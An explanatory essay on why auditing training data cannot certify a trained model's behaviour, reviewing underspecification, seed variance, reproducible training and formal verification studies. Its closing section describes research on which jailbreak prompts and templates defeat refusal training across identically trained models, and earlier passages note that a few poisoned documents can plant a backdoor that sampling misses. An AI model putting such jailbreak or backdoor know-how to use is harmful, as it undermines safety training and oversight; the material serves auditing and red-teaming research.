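# Why auditing training data alone cannot certify what a trained model will do

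## What a data audit checks, and what a certificate of behaviour would have to show

In a data audit, people, software or other models inspect the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, without testing the trained model. A certificate of behaviour is a formal assurance that a model has or lacks a stated behaviour, such as revealing personal data or treating male and female job applicants alike. A regulator or buyer relies on this assurance. The link between the audit and the certificate matters in practice because laws in the European Union and China already place duties on training data.

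Developers and outside auditors use data audits mostly for purposes that require no claim about a model's behaviour. They check whether licences permit training on the collected books, web pages and code. They also search for personal data, illegal content, and test questions in the training text that would inflate the model's scores. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list privacy, copyright and test contamination among the checks that access to data supports, and add that auditors can trace a model's faults to its datasets. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), data audits have supplied the evidence for legal challenges over copyright.

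*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "training-data auditing" to mean statistical tests of whether a developer trained a model on particular texts. Those tests start from the trained model, so they are not data audits in the sense above.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture specifies how many layers of computation the formula has and how they connect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models in unusual detail, at two sizes with 7 and 32 billion weights. Before training, the weights are random numbers, usually small. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model of the same name, built to be fully reproducible. Its initial weights come from a bell curve centred on zero with a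 standard deviation of 0.02.

Training then runs through the text in batches. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a loss function measures how far off those probabilities were. An algorithm called gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the size of the change. The documents are shuffled, and because each batch updates the weights left by the previous one, their order can affect the final model, which researchers call path dependence.

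Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one of 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant. It used example answers first, then pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training adjusts its weights to favour answers that earn a high reward. The model's answers do not exist before the reinforcement learning run begins, so no auditor can read them in advance.

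The developers also made choices that don't appear in any dataset. For the 32-billion-weight model, they ran the 100-billion-token stage twice in parallel and merged the two results. For the stage on example answers, they tried four learning rates before choosing a checkpoint (the model's weights saved at one point in training).

Hardware also affects a model's weights. Computers round nearly every result, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Different chips group numbers differently when adding thousands of them in parallel. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, two developers who follow identical instructions on different chips therefore end up with slightly different weights.

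### From a property of the data to a property of the model

All of this fits into one line:

f = A(S, r, h)

Here f is the trained model, A is the training process, and S is the data from every stage. The letter r covers the random elements, which are the starting weights, the order of the data and any uncontrolled variation in rounding. A random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, determines most of r. Everything else goes into h, including the architecture, the learning rate, the number of steps and the type of chip.

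A data audit establishes that S has some property P, for example that a hiring dataset contains as many women as men. A certificate needs a property Q of f, for example that the model recommends equally qualified women and men at equal rates. The step from P(S) to Q(f) is sound only if every r and h that the developer might have used leads from data with property P to a model with property Q. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, have a name for the mistake of treating one part of a system as if it were enough to judge the whole: an abstraction error. A certificate of behaviour that rests on a data audit alone risks exactly that. Whether it commits the error in a given case depends on four questions:

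- Was the audited data the data used?
- Did the auditor read enough of it?
- Does the data fix the model?
- Can a reader tell from the data what the model will do?

A developer can give auditors one corpus and train on another. Even an honest developer's corpus can differ from the data used in training. The published OPEN-1B dataset holds 450.5 billion tokens, but training used only 400 billion of them, so about a ninth of the data was left out, and the random seed determined which ninth. Small discrepancies can be serious. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off).

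The next obstacle is volume. OPEN-1B is a small model by current standards, but its dataset contains 332.2 million documents, which would take one person about 630 years to read at one minute each without a break. Random sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If 100 of those documents carried a backdoor, a random sample of one million would have about a 74% chance of missing all of them. Software can scan the whole corpus, but only for patterns someone has thought to specify.

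Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that even reading all of the right data is not enough, because the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. This is usually called underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that score equally on ordinary tests but differ elsewhere. The difference can decide what happens to a particular person, because models with nearly equal accuracy can make conflicting predictions about the same individual. This pattern is known as predictive multiplicity and is reviewed in *Same Model, Different People* (2026). In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of hiring, in which a single dataset can produce either a discriminatory or a non-discriminatory system, depending on how the developer uses it.

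A reader who knows every training example still has to work out how the model will generalize to inputs that were not among them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) poses this as a task in which auditors read a dataset and try to predict the hidden behaviour that training on it produces.

### A worked example with two weights

A very small model shows how complete knowledge of the training data can leave a model's behaviour undetermined. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its only weights. The training set has two points, (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. To fit the first point, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1. To fit the second, they must satisfy −w₁ − w₂ = −1, which is the same equation. So any of the infinitely many pairs of weights that add up to 1 fits the data perfectly.

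Gradient descent picks one of them. The mean squared error over the two points is

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

and its slope with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Because the two slopes are equal, every step moves both weights by the same amount. The sum w₁ + w₂ approaches 1, while the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps whatever value it had at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, training from (0, 0) goes to (0.2, 0.2), then to (0.32, 0.32), and settles at (0.5, 0.5). Other starting weights lead elsewhere:

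| Starting weights | Final weights | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (−1, −1) | Answer to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | −1 | −2 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. On the new input (1, −1), a model outputs w₁ − w₂, which training does not change. An auditor who has read the whole dataset and confirmed both labels therefore cannot tell from the data whether the output will be 0, 2 or −2. Adding a million more points with x₁ = x₂ would not settle this, but adding a single point off that line would. For example, if the developer adds (1, −1) with the label 0, training ends at the weights (0.5, 0.5) from any start. The original data is already sufficient for some new inputs, such as (2, 2), for which all three models output 2.

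The example is a small case of a known result, described in *Direction Matters* (2020). When many solutions fit a linear regression perfectly, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point. A different algorithm, or the same one with different settings, can favour a different solution (*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, 2018). In the two-weight model, for example, an algorithm that corrected only w₁ would go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and output 1 for the input (1, −1).

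Researchers have to train the same model several times to measure how much the starting weights affect its answers in practice. Real starting weights are small, and with OPEN-1B's standard deviation of 0.02, the two-weight models would typically disagree by only a few hundredths. But the size of the effect in a deep network can't be calculated this way, because changes in its answers are not simply proportional to changes in its starting weights.

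### A fixed model can still be an unknown one

The problem remains even when a developer removes every source of variation, as Donaghy and colleagues did. They used one seed, 42, to fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and they rewrote the arithmetic so that processors and graphics chips from different makers round identically. This made training roughly five times slower than with standard software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) likewise treats bit-exact reproducibility of large models as an engineering problem that people can solve if they accept tradeoffs. Anyone can now replay a step of the OPEN-1B run on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published record. S, r and h are all public, and together they determine every bit of f.

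None of this told the developers what the model would do, because even a perfectly repeatable computation has to be run before anyone knows its result. Replay proves that they trained the model as declared, and they state that it does not eliminate biases. To learn about the model's abilities they had to run benchmarks. It scored 48.6% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the plausible continuation of a short passage, and 1.5% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Training had already surprised them when, in one version of the run, the gradients began to creep upwards after about 116 billion tokens. The team had to investigate to find the cause, a fault in its own low-precision arithmetic.

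Conversely, the data in the two-weight example does not fix the model, but a reader can still predict with certainty how any perfectly fitted model will answer (2, 2). So an auditor who knows whether the data fixes the model does not yet know whether its behaviour can be predicted, or vice versa.

### Certifying a checkpoint and certifying a recipe

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need, at a minimum, to be able to query the trained model, because the same training ingredients can produce many different models. A certificate based on such queries covers only the checkpoint tested, and it has to specify the behaviour, the range of inputs, the tolerated failure rate and the confidence level. For example, an auditor can certify with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of inputs of some kind by drawing 299 such inputs at random and seeing no failures, because a model with a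 failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time. To certify a rate below one in a million at the same confidence, the auditor needs about three million tests without a failure. Casper and colleagues stress that this kind of evidence is far from complete, because there are too many possible inputs to cover and tests by query alone often miss backdoors and other rare failures.

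Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, show how a developer can certify a checkpoint's test score while keeping its weights secret. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce the stated score. For the operations the prototype covers, producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and checking it takes under half a second. The proof contains nothing about the training data or training history. It establishes a score on the auditor's texts, and any wider conclusion depends on how well the auditor chose them.

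A certificate of one model version's behaviour does not carry over to the next version. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave models narrow updates, each with a declared scope such as medical questions, and counted which multiple-choice answers changed. Only about 7 to 36% of the changed answers lay inside the declared scope. One medical update looked harmless because it raised accuracy on the other subjects by 1.1 points, but it changed 9.9% of the answers there. They could reduce such spillover to a certifiable level by also training the updated model to match the old one's answers on other prompts. They could not certify any update on open-ended chat, where just grouping the requests to an unchanged model differently altered the substance of 11 to 21% of its responses.

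A proof that an update changed the weights only slightly does not certify what the model will do. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that such a proof limits the change in the weights and not the behaviour. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

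A certificate for a data recipe, meaning a corpus and its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices, would be much broader. It would cover every model that developers might train from the recipe across the permitted values of r and h, or all but a small stated share of them. Guarantees this broad exist for some properties. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model trained under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single piece of the training data can change the probabilities of the possible outcomes of training. The limit holds for any seed. But it comes from the training method and would hold for other corpora too, so nobody could have obtained it by reading the data. It also concerns privacy, not conduct in general.

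For most behaviours there is no such theorem, so the evidence for a recipe has to come from repeated runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their seed, yet produced models that varied in how unequally they treated demographic groups. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from testing one run. An auditor who tests a single checkpoint and publishes the usual margin of error can therefore badly understate how differently another model trained on the same data may behave.

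## Google's underspecification study: fifty image classifiers from one dataset

The current use of the word "underspecification" goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, most of them at Google, retrained models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records without changing the data. In each field, the models scored alike on the usual test but differed on others. The training procedures were of production quality, and the models differed in ways a buyer would want a certificate to cover, such as accuracy on new equipment and reliance on gender stereotypes.

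### Underspecification and stress tests

Developers usually judge a model on a held-out test, a set of examples set aside at random from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues use this test to define underspecification as a property of the pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. An underspecified pipeline produces models that score equally well on the test, so it cannot select the one that will behave as the developer wants on other inputs.

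The team used stress tests, which run a model on specially designed inputs, to find differences that the held-out test misses. Some compare a model's accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use examples from a changed source, such as photographs with simulated snow. A third kind changes one detail of an input, such as "a man" to "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

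The Google study distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which a model scores better on the training data by learning the wrong behaviour. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that scored as well as possible on that data would have had to use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the fault, and an auditor could have spotted it by looking at the images. A pipeline can be underspecified without any such defect in its data, because the data contain too little information to separate the good solutions from the bad ones.

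Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. A rate of 0.1 fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. In the team's own simulation, as in the two-weight example, the starting point determined which solution gradient descent returned. Different starting values of D led to predicted peaks that could differ by orders of magnitude.

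### The image classifiers

For the main experiment, the team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pipeline and data were identical, and only the random seed changed. They then tested all fifty models on ImageNet's validation set and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs degraded by software, for example by pixelating or blurring. They also tested them on ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

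The researchers repeated the exercise with BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The thirty BiT models all started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning on ImageNet and the method for drawing new starting weights at that stage.

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between models in percentage points. The four kinds of damage are at the benchmark's highest intensity.

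| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 scores were about twenty times as spread out as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of fifty models would typically be half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Brightness changes and ObjectNet produced only two or three times the ordinary spread. In a later summary for general readers, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) wrote that performance on some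 tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard one, but the figures in the table support roughly one order of magnitude.

Across the fifty networks, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on each kind of damaged image was too weak to distinguish from zero. A developer therefore could not have used ordinary accuracy to pick the models that handled damaged images best. Accuracy on one kind of damage was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

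Pretraining on far more data made the models much more accurate on damaged images, but they still differed from one another. On images with altered contrast, the spread in accuracy among BiT models was more than twice that among the smaller networks. On average, two BiT models disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images. Part of that increase occurs because ObjectNet is harder, and models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree.

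### A new camera, and stereotypes about jobs

Among the study's medical cases, the clearest statistics are for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models that differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The ten models varied more in accuracy on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. The team calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even allowing for the smaller sample. Two of the models also gave risk estimates that were about equally trustworthy for the four familiar cameras but diverged for the fifth. A clinic that bought a new type of camera could therefore see a change in performance that depended on the model's random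 starting weights.

The evidence from a similar experiment on skin conditions is weaker. Of the four skin types the team examined, only one showed more variation between models than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The team calls this analysis exploratory.

Medical researchers have since begun to account for this problem in their statistics. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

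For language, the Google team used BERT, a model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times, which gave them 100 models. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this well, and their ratings correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90.

The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other occupations. The team then compared these ratings with the share of women in each job in the United States. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models and had little to do with how well a model performed the main task. So the same training data could produce models with stronger or weaker stereotyping. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun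 refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, which showed that the pretraining seed still had an effect after fine-tuning.

### One hundred BERTs and a misleading shortcut

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an even larger effect in language. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that produces the final answer.

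On new pairs from the same source, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer to 93% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, a sentence often follows from another that contains all the same words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. HANS includes pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

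The training data did determine some of the behaviour. All 100 models did well on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and all scored between 0% and 4% when the first sentence was in the passive voice. The seed mattered most for a few other constructions, and nobody could have identified those from the MNLI scores.

Later work suggests that the runs had found distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that researchers sorted the 100 models both by their success on the word-overlap pairs and by their position in the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training error for every possible setting of the weights. The two methods produced almost the same two groups. The models that used grammar lay in one basin of low error, and those that used the shortcut lay in another.

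McCoy and colleagues had kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and suspected that repeating the pretraining would add more variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with their five pretrained versions and found that the pretraining seed affected scores on HANS and most of their other stress tests. The 100 resulting models' ranking by ordinary MNLI accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their ranking on HANS (a correlation of 0.07). The team concluded that claims about an architecture or training method need stress tests on several seeds.

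McCoy and colleagues propose training data that cover more grammatical constructions as one remedy. This corresponds to adding a point off the line in the two-weight example, and a data audit could help by finding the gaps. But finding a misleading pattern in the data does not show that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for these separately. They first search a dataset for superficial patterns that go with particular labels. In MNLI, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are nearly three times as high when "never" appears. They then edit the pattern out of a pair, keep the meaning relation the same, and check whether the trained model's answer changes.

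BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested this way. RoBERTa, a related model fine-tuned on the same data, relied on only six. For models that judge whether a review is positive or negative, the researchers found patterns in the data but no sign that the models depended on them. Finding the patterns is a form of data audit, but testing whether a model relies on them requires the model.

### Jordan's reply

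Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the observed variation between training runs is an artifact of small test sets. An earlier version was titled *Calibrated Chaos*, with a subtitle describing the variation as "harmless and inevitable".

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. To find out whether the higher-scoring runs were really better, he split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so almost none of their advantage carried over.

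His explanation is that each run makes roughly independent errors. Suppose that a fraction eᵢ of all runs gets image i wrong, and that an error on one image does not make an error on another more likely. The error rate on n images then varies between runs like an average of n separate coin tosses, with a variance of

(1/n²) × the sum over all images of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Any variance beyond what the coin tosses produce suggests that some runs are better or worse overall. For CIFAR-10, the coin tosses alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From this small excess, Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The estimate for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.034 points.

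In this case, the recipe does fix a property of the model. If a certificate promised only average accuracy on inputs like the training data, a regulator could test one or two runs of a stable pipeline and learn nearly everything they needed to know about the others. Not all pipelines are that stable. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT on a small dataset, true accuracy varied by about 2 points between seeds, ten times as much as for the base version.

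Networks with equal average accuracy can also give different answers on individual images. Two of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, trained with different seeds, disagreed on about 5% of test images. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 produced almost as much disagreement as changing the seed. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues likewise found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds.

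Language models can also have stable average scores but unstable individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out as abnormal. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models have at most 410 million weights, far fewer than current chat models, so the effect of the seed on chat models needs separate experiments. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports that fine-tuning with different seeds produces significant variation in both overall scores and individual predictions.

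### Inputs unlike the training data

Jordan also found that the reassuring result does not hold when the test images differ in kind from the training images. He tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on sketches, artistic renderings and ObjectNet, and the standard deviation of true accuracy rose from 0.034 points to between 0.18 and 0.26. On sketches, the best and worst of fifty runs would differ by more than a point on average. On a new set of ordinary photographs collected to match ImageNet, the standard deviation was only 0.07 points.

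These differences are small compared with the 66-point range on HANS, but they are real differences between models and would not disappear with a larger test set. Jordan says the cause is unknown but notes that his results fit a theory from Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They showed, in a simple statistical model, that the starting weights have more influence on kinds of input that never appear in the training data. The input (1, −1) was of this kind in the two-weight example.

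Jordan's result and the Google team's are compatible, because training runs can be nearly interchangeable on average over familiar inputs and still differ on unfamiliar ones. Certificates of safe behaviour mostly concern unfamiliar inputs, such as those that arise when a hospital changes its cameras, users write in ways the developer did not anticipate, or an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails. These inputs are not random draws from the training distribution.

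### Mathematical certificates for ten seeds

Sampled tests can miss rare failures, so for some narrow properties researchers use mathematical proof instead. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined how much such proofs depend on the seed. The property they studied is local robustness. For a network f, an image x and a small distance ε, it requires that

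f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

where f(x) is the category that the network chooses. To prove this, a program called a verifier calculates limits on what the network's outputs can be across the whole region at once. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

A successful proof covers every image in the region, including any an attacker might construct. But it applies only to the region around one image and to one network, because the calculation uses that network's exact weights. It shows that small changes to the image cannot alter the chosen category, but not that the category is correct. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also lead verifiers to wrong verdicts.

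Le and Cao trained ten small networks, differing only in random seed, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained another ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. For each network, they then used a leading verifier to try to prove local robustness around 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

The digit networks had almost identical accuracy, averaging 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54 of the 100 images, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 images, and the best and worst networks were about 83 images apart. For the Mars networks, the largest standard deviation was 12 images, where the average was 39 images.

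The study is small, and some of the spread may come from the verifier. A failed or timed-out proof attempt does not show that a network is fragile, so seeds may differ partly in how easy their networks are to analyse. Still, a buyer who needs the proof could not have learned from reading the digit dataset, or even from testing the finished network's accuracy, whether the verifier could certify most of the images or very few.

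Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's explanation applies here, and a short calculation supports them for the digits. If success on each of the 100 images were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of the number of successes would be at most 5. The observed standard deviation is 29, nearly six times that, so these networks must differ in some consistent way.

Splitting the images into two sets of fifty gave similar results. For the digits, the networks with many proofs in the first set also had many in the second, with a correlation of at least 96.6% at every distance tested. For the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, at ε = 0.0006. The standard deviation there was 5.9 images, not much more than chance alone could produce, so a network could easily lead on one set of images by luck and not on the next. With only ten networks, the 31.1% is very uncertain, and the true correlation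 could plausibly lie anywhere from about −40% to 80%.

A developer might respond by training ten networks and selling the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test images, and that a large gain from changing the seed isn't evidence that the network has learned the structure of its task. Each proof depends only on the network's weights, so it stays valid however the developer chose the network. But on data like the Mars images, the chosen network may do no better than the others on the next fifty images, and the developer has to run the verifier again to find out.

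## Repeated pretraining on the same data: which jailbreaks work on which model

None of the models in Google's underspecification study or the other seed experiments described so far had learned to refuse harmful requests. Chat models learn this in post-training. Before release, developers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that phrase a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it, but they usually test a single checkpoint. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produces a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

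### 150 models from 25 recipes

The experiment required several complete pretraining runs on each of many corpora. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) had already provided such a collection, built to test how well small experiments predict the best corpus for a larger model. It covers 25 data recipes. At the largest size, 1 billion weights, each recipe has three runs of 100 billion tokens that differ only in their seed.

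Chang and colleagues gave these 75 pretrained models the same post-training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. About 13% of the example answers came from public safety datasets. The team post-trained each model twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks, 20 times per prompt. Another model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals, and its profile is the set of all 3,212 failure rates.

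### Measuring whether two models fail on the same prompts

The team compared models by the correlation between their profiles. It is close to 1 if two models have their high and low failure rates on the same prompts, even if one of them fails more often overall. But a rate based on 20 answers contains sampling noise, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

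corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ × ρᵦ)

Here r is the raw correlation between models a and b. The reliability of each model, ρ, is the expected correlation between its profile and a second profile made from 20 fresh answers per prompt. The team estimated it by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. In the recipe they studied most closely, reliabilities were about 0.945. Models from the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930, and dividing by 0.945 gives a corrected value of 0.984. For models from different runs, the raw value was 0.767 and the corrected value was 0.811.

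The averages over all 25 recipes are almost the same. The table also shows how often a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also works at least 90% of the time on the other. For the 10% of prompts on which one model fails most often, the last column gives the other model's failure rate as a percentage of the first model's.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreak also reliable on the other model | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth |
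|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three averages was the same in every recipe. The least similar pair from the same pretraining run had a higher correlation (0.966) than the most similar pair from two runs of the same recipe (0.857).

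Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between same-run and different-run pairs in models with 150 million and 300 million weights. The gap also reappeared when they replaced the safety examples with examples from other public datasets.

A weakness of the study is its judge, WildGuard. It caught nearly all real failures, but in an audit of the 150 models, human annotators confirmed only about half of the failures it reported. Models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so a repeated mistake by WildGuard could make them look more alike than they are. To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without seeing WildGuard's verdicts. Their labels gave uncorrected correlations of 0.635 between models from the same run and 0.479 between models from different runs. The difference is 0.156, with a 95% interval of 0.036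 to 0.294, so the labels support a real difference but leave its size uncertain.

### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed determines which jailbreaks work on a model. If it did, a developer could publish the seed with the data, and anyone could train an equivalent model. The team pretrained one of the models twice more from its own seed, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe and far below the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run.

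The remaining difference comes from the hardware and software. Rounding varies between types of chip, and even between repeats of the same calculation on one machine. In a short test, the weights of two runs with the same seed on the same machine differed by about 2.5 parts per million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of a full run of 69,369 steps, the repeated model's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a model trained from a different seed. Its ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal this difference and lay within the normal spread between seeds.

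The original run used different machines from the two repeats, but this had little effect. The repeats correlated with each other at 0.851 and with the original at 0.839 and 0.842, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The team also trained two models that each took their starting weights from one earlier run and their data order from another. Pairs that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order. Pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

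These repeats cover a single recipe, and even the small advantage of a shared seed is doubtful. On harmless prompts, which the models sometimes refused by mistake, runs from the same seed agreed slightly less than runs from different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). But the repeats do show that an auditor who knows the data, the code and the seed still can't determine which jailbreaks will work, unless the developer also fixes every rounding step, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B.

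### What testers learn from one checkpoint

Many public jailbreaks are templates that can be wrapped around different harmful requests. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 templates by their success on each model. Two models from the same pretraining run shared the same best template in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for models from different runs of the same recipe.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts and several may be almost equally good. Larger leads are less likely to be due to chance. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run. For leads above 20 points, the order reversed 0.05% and 8.9% of the time, respectively.

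A model's profile can identify the pretraining run it came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. The match came from the right run every time, and in 98% of cases when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar test for the recipe, using models from runs that were not in the reference profiles, succeeded for 24 of 50 models, where guessing would have found two. The data therefore has a recognisable effect on a model's weak points, but a much smaller one than the run does.

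Chang and colleagues traced part of the difference to a signal inside the models. Whether a model refuses depends partly on how strongly a prompt activates one direction in its internal calculations. In 12 pairs of models from different runs, they replaced one model's activation on each prompt with the other's. Changing this one number per prompt raised the agreement between the two models' profiles about halfway from the usual level between runs to the level within a run. An auditor would need access to the trained weights to measure such a signal.

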